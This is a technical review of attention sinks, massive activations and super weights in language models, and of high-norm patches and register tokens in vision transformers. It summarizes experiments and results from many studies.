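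Barbero and colleagues saw the same dependence in models with 120 million parameters. When every training example began with the start marker, removing the marker after training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). Models trained without a fixed marker also reached a loss of about 2.7, and they used whatever token came first as the sink. A model therefore does not need the marker to form a sink, but it can come to rely on the marker if trained with it.

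### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained dozens of small Llama-style models to find out what produces sinks. For each head they averaged the attention that all $T$ positions of a text give to the first token, and counted the head if the average exceeded 0.3:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{(l,h)}_{i1} > 0.3\right],$$

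where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The standard model had about 60 million parameters without its embeddings, and trained for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Its sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them. Sinks disappeared when the researchers kept the number of steps but greatly reduced the amount of distinct text, and a further check indicated that overfitting wasn't the reason.

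| Model | Sink rate on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (weight decay 0.1) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| No weight decay | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 5 | 0.01% | 5.24 |
| No position encoding | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Extra learned key with a value of zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights adding up to 1 | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid attention, no such constraint | 0.44% | 3.70 |

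Weight decay strengthens sinks up to a point but isn't necessary for them. At a weight decay of 5, the sinks disappear because the model hardly learns anything. Sinks also form without position encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position.

The layout of the training data determines where the sink forms. Replacing the first token of every training example with a random one left the sink on the first token and raised the sink rate to 27.03 percent. The sink moved to the second token when the first two were both random, and to the second or third position when one fixed token always stood there.

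In the row with the extra key, each head can attend to a learned key that represents no token and has a value of zero. About 73 percent of heads then had a sink on this key, and none had one on the first token. Gu and colleagues then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector and increased its length. With one such vector at its greatest length, 1.51 percent of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 25.88 percent used the first token. This is strong evidence for the do-nothing explanation, because the only thing that changed was how much attending to the key would add to the output.

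The last two rows test the role of softmax. Sigmoid attention turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 on its own, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks almost vanished in this model, but they came back when the researchers divided the same weights by their sum. The constraint that weights must add up to 1 therefore matters more than the exponential function in softmax. In models with 1 billion parameters, unconstrained sigmoid attention reduced the sink rate from 45.11 to 2.46 percent, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. (To apply the same measure, Gu and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid weights after training.)

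The constraint alone doesn't guarantee a sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a softmax model by changing only the training objective. Their models had about a million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones. But it fits the explanation, since a head needs a sink only if its task sometimes requires it to do nothing.

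It remains unclear how a model distinguishes the first token without position encoding. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) proposes that sinks form on tokens whose values have not mixed with different ones, which is always true of the first token. Texts that repeat one word can test this. Mixing identical values changes nothing, so all the repeated tokens should look like a first token. Attention matched this prediction in several Llama and Qwen models. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B, and Pythia-1B had almost no sink on the first token to begin with.

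### Do sinks keep tokens from blending together?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks, besides giving idle heads a place to put their weight, keep many heads inactive and so prevent what they call over-mixing. Attention averages information across positions, and a deep model does this dozens of times. Over-mixing occurs when too much averaging makes the vectors at different positions alike and the model loses the distinctions between them.

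To make the argument precise, they ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{i = k_0,\,k_1,\,\ldots,\,k_L = j}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar A^{(l)}_{k_l k_{l-1}}, \qquad \bar A_{ab} = \sum_{h} A^{(h)}_{ab} + \frac{\delta_{ab}}{H}.$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all routes by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$. In each layer, the information either moves to another position or stays where it is. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. In a model with one head per layer, if a sink makes every weight between ordinary tokens 23 times smaller, as in the earlier example, a route with one move contributes at least 23 times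 less, and a route with two moves at least 529 times less.

The formula is an upper limit, so it shows that sinks can restrain mixing but not that a model without them would mix too much. It also leaves out how changing a token affects the attention weights.

To test this directly, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much more to other positions when they left out the start marker. Leaving it out also made the attention maps smoother and, on long addition problems, moved the vectors at different positions closer together. These results agree with the argument, but leaving out the marker may also damage the model in other ways. Such damage can be severe, since their own small models collapsed without a marker.

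Their account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, which have more tokens to mix. Small models trained on 128-token stretches had almost no sinks, and the rate generally rose with training length, although all the models reached similar losses. The do-nothing explanation predicts this too, since a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid.

Larger models should also have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the start marker more than 80 percent of their attention rises from 45.97 percent at 8 billion parameters to 73.49 percent at 70 billion and 78.29 percent at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues, using a lower threshold, found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families, Pythia.

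*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measured token mixing across the layers of several models. The score falls abruptly from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers, about where sinks become common. Some decrease is nearly automatic, because attention weight that goes to a sink can't go to other tokens. The measurement confirms that sinks accompany less mixing, but it can't show that models develop sinks to reduce mixing.

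### Defect or useful solution?

Attention sinks cause other problems besides the collapse in long texts. They make attention maps hard to interpret, because a large weight on the first token doesn't mean that the model uses its content. The extreme activations that accompany sinks also make low-precision storage less accurate. One view is that sinks are therefore a flaw that developers should remove. Another is that models learn sinks because they solve a real problem, so removing them without a substitute would do harm.

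A proof by Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, supports parts of both views. The task resembles that of the apostrophe head. At one marked position, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, not counting the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. For a single attention layer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At an unmarked position, softmax still has to distribute a total weight of 1.
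2. If much of it goes to ordinary tokens, the output can be zero only if the layer turns those tokens into values near zero.
3. At the marked position, the layer needs the content of the same tokens to compute their average, so their values can't all be near zero.
4. The weight at unmarked positions must therefore go to the start marker, whose value can be zero without losing anything.

For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that solves the task exactly without a sink by replacing softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into weights of exactly zero. Trained models behaved as the proofs predict.

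So a task can require a sink under softmax but not under another form of attention. Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary language modelling doesn't contain enough such tasks to make sinks necessary. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that they could suppress sinks without making language modelling worse. In their experiments, sinks depended mainly on the number of dimensions available for attention and the lengths of the training texts. They say sinks have a different function, which is to make some heads concentrate on nearby words. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models also did about as well as their softmax models.

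These results don't refute the over-mixing argument, because changes to attention can limit mixing without a sink. For example, a head may be able to give every token a small weight, or a gate may scale down the head's output. To test the argument, someone would have to measure whether mixing stays low in models without sinks. If such a model mixed freely and still performed well, preventing over-mixing could hardly be the reason for sinks.

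Some sinks do affect what the model computes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied image-recognition transformers and found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. Some have values near zero, and setting those values to zero changed little. Others have values of ordinary size and send the same information to many positions, and removing their contribution substantially changed the model's final representations. An attention map alone therefore can't show whether a sink is safe to remove. However, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that interventions on the sinks in an image generator didn't reduce image quality. It is unclear how far either result applies to language models.

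*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies. It treats the softmax constraint as the basic reason that sinks arise, and the over-mixing argument as one of several complementary accounts of what sinks do. It finds no single theory that connects these accounts. Training is the least understood part. High attention to a token and a small value vector for that token seem to reinforce each other, but researchers have not worked out how this starts or what makes the value vector shrink.

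## Massive activations: a few values thousands of times larger than the rest

The token that serves as an attention sink usually also has extreme values in the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, a typical coordinate is about 0.2 in size, but one coordinate of the first token reaches about 2,600. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values and defines an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at the same layer.

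### Where they occur

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

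Llama-2-7B produces about 40,000 activations per layer for a short sentence, and at most four of them are massive. These occur in the same coordinates whatever the text. They appear suddenly, reaching full size in the second layer, then stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, after which they shrink.

Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions are large at many tokens. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied the definition from *LLM.int8()* to the two Llama models, they found 10 outlier dimensions in one and 25 in the other, none of which contained massive activations.

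### Constants that the model depends on

To test whether these values matter, the researchers changed only the massive activations, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks.

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
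| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The averages came from 100 other texts, so the massive activations work like a constant bias, and their exact values carry almost no information about the text the model is reading.

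Massive activations act as a bias through attention. In Llama-2-7B, the tokens that carry them add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position, and a similar one in different texts. Mingjie Sun and colleagues therefore trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value, so that it could add a constant without using a token. This model did not develop massive activations, while a standard GPT-2 and one with a learned sink token at the start did. All three performed equally well. The experiment used only a small model, but it suggests that large models develop massive activations because standard attention gives them no simpler way to store such a constant.

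### How the first token gets its huge values

The process begins with attention. Since the first token attends only to itself, the layer's output for it is a fixed matrix times its own (normalized) vector:

$$r_1 = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, x_1,$$

where $W_V^{(h)}$ computes the value vector of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps it back to the residual stream. At later positions the output usually mixes several tokens.

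In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that this fixed transformation steers almost any token towards a direction that a later MLP amplifies. They tried every vocabulary entry of seven models in the first position, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent produced massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values, which is typical of under-trained tokens. Full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations in later positions, because they attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

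The amplification depends on the type of MLP, mentioned under outlier dimensions, that multiplies two projections of the same vector:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and each entry of the product is one neuron. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron's output can therefore grow with the square of the input.

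Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in each of six models a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894 in the second layer. In one text of random tokens, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. Suppose a neuron reads only this coordinate, $x$, with a positive gate weight $a$ and an "up" weight $b$, and writes its result with weight $c$. For large $x$ the output is about

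$$a\,b\,c\,x^2,$$

so raising $x$ from 1 to 8.8 makes the output at least 77 times larger. In Llama-3.2-1B nearly all of the effect passes through one neuron, number 1417, which writes mainly to a few coordinates. In the other five models two or three neurons share the work, and in some of them the controlling coordinate has to be strongly negative instead.

Mao and colleagues tested this by feeding the MLP random vectors. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest number in a vector to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. Random vectors have no meaning, so the MLP must respond to the coordinate itself.

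They also disagree with part of the earlier explanation, in which Shangwen Sun and colleagues derived the quadratic growth by assuming that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged for these tokens. That was roughly true of only one of the six models, Llama-2-7B. The growth is still quadratic, however, for any sufficiently large input.

Normalization also contributes to the jump in activation size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Qwen3-4B, where the jump happens at layer 7. At that layer, much of the size of the first token's vector is in coordinates with large normalization gains, so the normalization step before the MLP enlarges it more than it enlarges other tokens' vectors. The paper describes one such layer in every model examined, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues found two in Qwen2.5-7B.

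Massive activations can form without a gated MLP. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all its MLPs, and its largest activation still reached 637. In that model, the values built up over several layers instead of jumping in one.

### From a huge value to a fixed key

The huge values persist in the residual stream because the middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers cancel the huge values by adding almost the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP of layer 31 does this.

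In between, each layer normalizes the vector before using it. In Llama-2-7B, the vector has 4,096 coordinates, and the two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Together they raise the root mean square to about 46. If all gains are 1, normalization turns them into about 55 and −32 and shrinks a typical coordinate from 0.2 to 0.004, which removes almost everything that distinguished this token from another.

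Every token with massive activations therefore enters attention as nearly the same vector, and each head computes nearly the same key for it, whatever the text. If a head's usual queries lie closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, the head has an attention sink. In other heads, the queries lie closer to ordinary keys, and attention depends on the text.

### Super weights

Since a few neurons produce the massive activations, a few weights can have an enormous influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. To find one, they look for a layer where the input and output of the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ each contain an extreme value. The position of the input value gives the weight's column, and the position of the output value gives its row, so one run on one prompt is enough to locate it.

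The original Llama-7B has one super weight, in its third layer. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| Without the super weight, but with the massive activation restored | 50.09% | 720.57 |

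Removing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75 percent, so the weight largely creates it. But restoring the activation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The weight writes to the same coordinate at every position, so it probably also does something useful at other tokens. Without the weight, the model tends to predict common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent.

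Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, though Phi-3-mini has six. Instruction training did not change their locations. Knowing these locations helps with quantization. When the researchers kept the massive activations in high precision, simple rounding of the remaining activations became competitive with SmoothQuant, which needs sample data for calibration.

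Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal of super weights at the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose to at least 3,543 in each. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models. A simpler reading is that they removed the wrong weights, because size alone doesn't identify a super weight. One of the five unaffected models was Llama-3.2-1B, in which Mao and colleagues later found massive activations and the neuron that produces them.

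Mixture-of-experts models may have something similar at the level of whole experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to such models.

### Why models fail to keep repeating a word

If early layers recognize the first token by its attention output, any other token with the same output should activate the same neurons. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* to explain why some models eventually drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word many times. That text can include memorized training data.

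Suppose $k$ tokens come before a run of $n$ copies of one word. In the first layer all the copies have the same value vector $v$. If $s_j$ are the attention scores for the earlier tokens and $t_m$ those for the copies, a head's output at the last copy is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{t_m}\, v}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j} + \sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{t_m}} \;\longrightarrow\; v \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

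The scores are bounded, so the copies' share of the weight approaches 1 as their number grows. If all scores are equal and 10 tokens come first, those tokens have half the weight after 10 copies and 1 percent after 990. A word alone at the start of a text also gets exactly $v$. Yona and colleagues prove that the whole model's representation of the last copy approaches that of the single word. The same averaging explains why repeated tokens received attention like a first token in the Llama and Qwen tests described under attention sinks.

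In Llama-2-7B, the vectors of repeated words grew longer as the repetition continued, until they were about as long as the start marker's. Two neurons in the second layer, 7890 and 10411, were responsible. Setting them to zero shortened the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated words.

Other researchers found the same neurons using different methods. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in this model connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where Mingjie Sun and colleagues had seen massive activations. Mao and colleagues identified both neurons from the model's weights and the direction of the MLP's output. The agreement is strong evidence that the neurons produce the massive activations, though it doesn't explain why these neurons, rather than others, came to do so during training.

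The correction changes a single neuron in Llama-2-7B, neuron 7890. It records the neuron's activation at the second token of the text, where it is normally low, and uses that value at all later positions, so only the first token can activate the neuron strongly. Yona and colleagues show with sample outputs that the corrected model no longer drifts in the same way. This result is better evidence for their explanation than the similar vector lengths, because the correction changes only the proposed cause.

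They describe the effect on five ordinary benchmarks as negligible. Llama-2-7B's scores changed by −0.18 to +0.97 points. Mistral-7B lost 0.48 to 1.11 points on each benchmark, a small decline that looks real. The correction also keeps neuron 7890's activation low at full stops and newlines, where Llama-2-7B normally has massive activations too, so the ones at the first token may be nearly enough to maintain its scores.

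The explanation has gaps. Repeating some words, such as "dust", did not produce a sink in Llama-2-7B, and the number of repetitions needed differed widely between models. The first layer's method of detecting the first token was also specific to Llama-2. How a false sink leads to memorized text is still unknown. The correction acts after the first attention layer, so that layer still can't distinguish a long run of one word from a single instance of it.

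### One phenomenon or two?

Shi and colleagues attribute attention sinks to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, sinks are prominent in the layer after the jump, where the first token's vector has become almost the same for every text. To make this vector less rigid, they zeroed the coordinates with the largest normalization gains before attention, which weakened the sink. Zeroing 10 percent of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91, but zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.89.

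Their own attention maps complicate this view, because a sink is already visible in layer 7, where attention runs before the MLP that creates the massive activation. They attribute this early sink to a direction that the first token's vector already has by then.

Mao and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the gating coordinate's value for the first token in Llama-3.2-1B and measuring the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was normally 0.89. When the value was sufficiently negative, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 0.46. Some of this remaining attention doesn't reflect a sink, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token text, even attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29. The sink in this trained model therefore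 depends heavily on the massive activations, but perhaps not completely.

Training new models shows whether one can develop without the other. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one aspect of the design or training at a time.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
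| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

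Most current models normalize what an attention or MLP block reads but not what it adds to the residual stream, so a block can add a value of any size. Normalizing the output as well reduced the largest activation by a factor of seven but left the sink rate almost unchanged. Squashing each coordinate separately prevents a few huge values from shrinking all the others, so the model can no longer use those values to produce a constant vector. The model with this change had even more sinks than the standard one, and it still used the first token but marked it differently.

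The last row shows the reverse. When only predictions with a long context counted towards the loss, most sinks disappeared, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. (Some changes affect both: attention gates that depend on the current input nearly eliminated sinks and massive activations together.)

Massive activations and attention sinks can therefore occur without each other. The models from Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which kept their sinks without outliers, also suggest this. The results from trained models are compatible with it, because a standard model learns to build its sinks out of massive activations, and removing them afterwards damages the sinks. A model trained without massive activations learns a different way to form sinks. For a developer who mainly wants easier quantization, normalization is therefore a more direct target than attention.

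## Spots in the attention maps of vision models, and the register tokens added to remove them

Models that process images also develop a few tokens with abnormally large values. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. It treats these vectors as tokens and usually adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image.

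Researchers often plot how much attention the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. In DINO, a 2021 model that learned from unlabelled images, these attention maps roughly outline the main objects. LOST, an algorithm that uses DINO's features to draw a box around an object without labels, worked poorly with DINO's stronger successor, DINOv2. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated why.

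### Bright spots on plain background

DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots on some patches of plain background, and the vectors for these patches were unusually long. At the output of the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm below 100, but 2.37 percent had a norm above 150.

The high-norm patches emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them, starting at about 300 million parameters. Darcet and colleagues found similar spots in OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled ones. Both had spots at a smaller model size too. The original DINO had none, and the researchers could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the spots.

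Before the first layer, the affected patches closely resembled their neighbours, so a model could overwrite them without losing much information. The spots appeared more often in certain vertical stripes because DINOv2's training code shrank a 16-by-16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first. With smoothing, the spots still appeared but no longer clustered in stripes.

### Information about the whole image

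To see what the high-norm patches contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that predict a property from a single vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct | |
| The patch's pixels | Error 18.38 | Error 25.23 | |
| Object in the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct | 86.0% correct |
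| Aircraft model | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct | 87.3% correct |
| Car model | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct | 91.5% correct |

High-norm patches had lost much of the information about their own part of the image, yet one of them, usually from the background, was nearly as good as the class token for identifying an aircraft. The gap between high-norm and ordinary patches on ImageNet was small in this test. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same type of model and found a larger gap, with ordinary patches scoring 50.04 percent and high-norm patches 68.33 percent.

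Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store and process information about the whole image. This doesn't harm image classification, but it can hurt tasks that need an accurate description of every patch, such as segmentation, which labels each pixel.

### Giving the model spare tokens

If models store information in patch tokens because they have nowhere else to put it, adding spare tokens should prevent this. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens that do not come from the image and called them registers. Each register starts as a learned vector, passes through every layer with the other tokens during both training and use, and is dropped at the output.

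"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of model, each trained with and without four registers. In the table, the object-discovery score is the percentage of images in which LOST's box overlaps enough with a real object. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | Object discovery, without → with registers | Segmentation, without → with | ImageNet accuracy, without → with |
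|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 |

The high-norm patches disappeared from all three models, and the attention maps became smooth. Object discovery improved greatly in two of the models, although DINOv2 still did worse than the original DINO, which scores 61.9. The other gains were small. OpenCLIP's object discovery didn't benefit, probably because LOST used that model's value vectors, in which the spots were already invisible. (Attention sinks in language models likewise tend to have small value vectors.)

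In DINOv2, adding registers moved the high norms from patches to the registers. The registers also took on the information that high-norm patches had held, since a probe on a register identified aircraft with 71.1 percent accuracy, close to the 73.3 percent for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. Ordinary patches kept about the same information about their position and pixels as before. One register was enough to remove the spots from the attention maps, and four add less than 2 percent to the computation.

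This is good evidence that models will use spare tokens for whatever purpose the high-norm patches served. It doesn't show how a model creates such patches, and the fix requires training a model from scratch.

### The neurons that create the spots

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms to a few neurons. In a small OpenCLIP model, the norms of certain patches jump in the MLP of layer 6, and the class token then attends strongly to those patches. Fewer than 10 neurons in that layer are consistently very active at these patches. In the DINOv2 model with 300 million parameters, the jump comes at layer 17 and involves fewer than 25 neurons.

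To find these "register neurons" and control them, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on many images and mark the patches whose norms exceed a threshold.
2. They average each neuron's activation over the marked patches, in the layers up to the jump, and select the neurons with the highest averages (10 for OpenCLIP, 45 for DINOv2).
3. For a new image, they find each selected neuron's highest activation at any token, copy it to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

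The high norm then appears at the chosen token. Jiang and colleagues could place spots wherever they chose, even in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had no such effect, even when they copied the register neurons' large activations into them. The position of the spots therefore depends on the register neurons specifically.

To remove the spots without retraining the model, Jiang and colleagues add one token outside the image, which starts as a vector of zeros, and move the activations there. The table compares this "test-time register" with trained registers in DINOv2.

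| DINOv2, 300 million parameters | Object discovery | Segmentation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 32.2 | 48.2 | 86.3 |
| Four trained registers | 56.2 | 49.1 | 86.7 |
| One test-time register | 53.8 | 49.1 | 86.3 |

The test-time register provides most of the benefit of trained registers. Jiang and colleagues note that the model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so the remaining differences may be partly due to chance. Adding a test-time register hardly changed object discovery in OpenCLIP (30.8 to 30.9), as was also the case with trained registers.

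Simply switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 percent, so the model depends on having the large values somewhere. The probes could not show this dependence, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a high-norm patch loses its own content. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP is based on, can misclassify an object if someone writes the wrong word on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5 percent of the time. When they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5 percent, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image (7.6 percent).

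A short additional training stage can also repair a finished model. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) adds registers to a trained model and trains it to reproduce cleaned-up features from the original. The method needs no labels, but on DINOv2 it sometimes did worse than an earlier cleaning method.

### Registers in later models

Meta published versions of its DINOv2 model with four registers and also used four in DINOv3, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues report that high-norm patches had reappeared at this scale and that registers removed them. In a shortened training run, registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.4 to 86.6 percent and lowered the segmentation score from 53.2 to 53.0. Two changes to the attention formula did worse than registers on both measures. The clean feature maps are a stronger reason to add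 registers than the benchmark scores, which would hardly justify them alone.

Registers did not remove every kind of outlier from DINOv3. A few coordinates still became extremely large at all patches and grew throughout training. They resemble the outlier dimensions of language models, but removing them from the finished DINOv3 model changed its performance little, whereas language models tend to collapse when their outlier dimensions are removed. Penalizing DINOv3's large coordinates during training did reduce performance.

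*ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, also includes four registers by default. Its attention maps are cleaner than those of earlier models, but the paper credits this to registers and a new position encoding together.

### Does the working-memory explanation hold?

Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but several did not hold for other models. Small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP also had high-norm patches, and the smaller of two OpenCLIP models had higher norms than the larger one. In the 300-million-parameter DINOv2, some bright spots in the attention maps were on patches with ordinary norms.

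The explanation fits least well for models that process an image at several resolutions. In one of these, PVT-b2, classification was less accurate from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones (63.54 against 69.29 percent), and a probe identified the position of the high-norm patches every time, as would happen if they always occurred in the same place. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that registers work but that the origin of the high norms is still unknown.

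*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) offers a rival account, in which the high norms are a late symptom. It measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the labelled object. A convolutional network, an older design that combines neighbouring pixels, scored 68.4 percent. A vision transformer scored 42.7 percent, and 41.5 percent with registers. For OpenCLIP, registers lowered the score from 39.8 to 37.6 percent. DINO, which has no high-norm patches, also scored only about 45 percent.

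Cheng Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". Most training objectives judge only the description of the whole image, and many patches show background. Attention lets information about the object spread into those patches, and the class token collects it from there. Two results support this account:

- Covering the half of the patches most similar to the class token hardly affected accuracy, so those patches had contributed little of their own.
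- Restricting attention to small windows raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, though accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent.

The score was low in their vision transformer from the start of training, whereas DINOv2's high norms appeared only after a third of training. Their own remedy builds the image description from a selection of patches that tends to favour the object. It raised the score from 42.7 to 55.1 percent and also removed the high norms.

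In both accounts, background patches store information about the whole image. The accounts differ on whether giving the model somewhere else to store that information is enough. Doing so clearly improves object discovery with DINOv2, but it doesn't make the class token resemble the object's patches.

### Clean maps can mislead

Removing the spots makes an attention map easier to read, but not necessarily more informative. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, let the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared each output with the normal one. In the two smaller models, the output from patches alone was nearly normal. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the output from registers alone was closer to normal than the output from patches alone.

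For one image, the part of the output that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the whole output, so the two were practically unrelated. The clean attention map for that image shows which patches the class token attended to, but those patches had almost no effect on the output. The last attention map is also a poor guide to what shaped the output in the largest model without registers, because the class token there mostly carries over what it had already collected in earlier layers.

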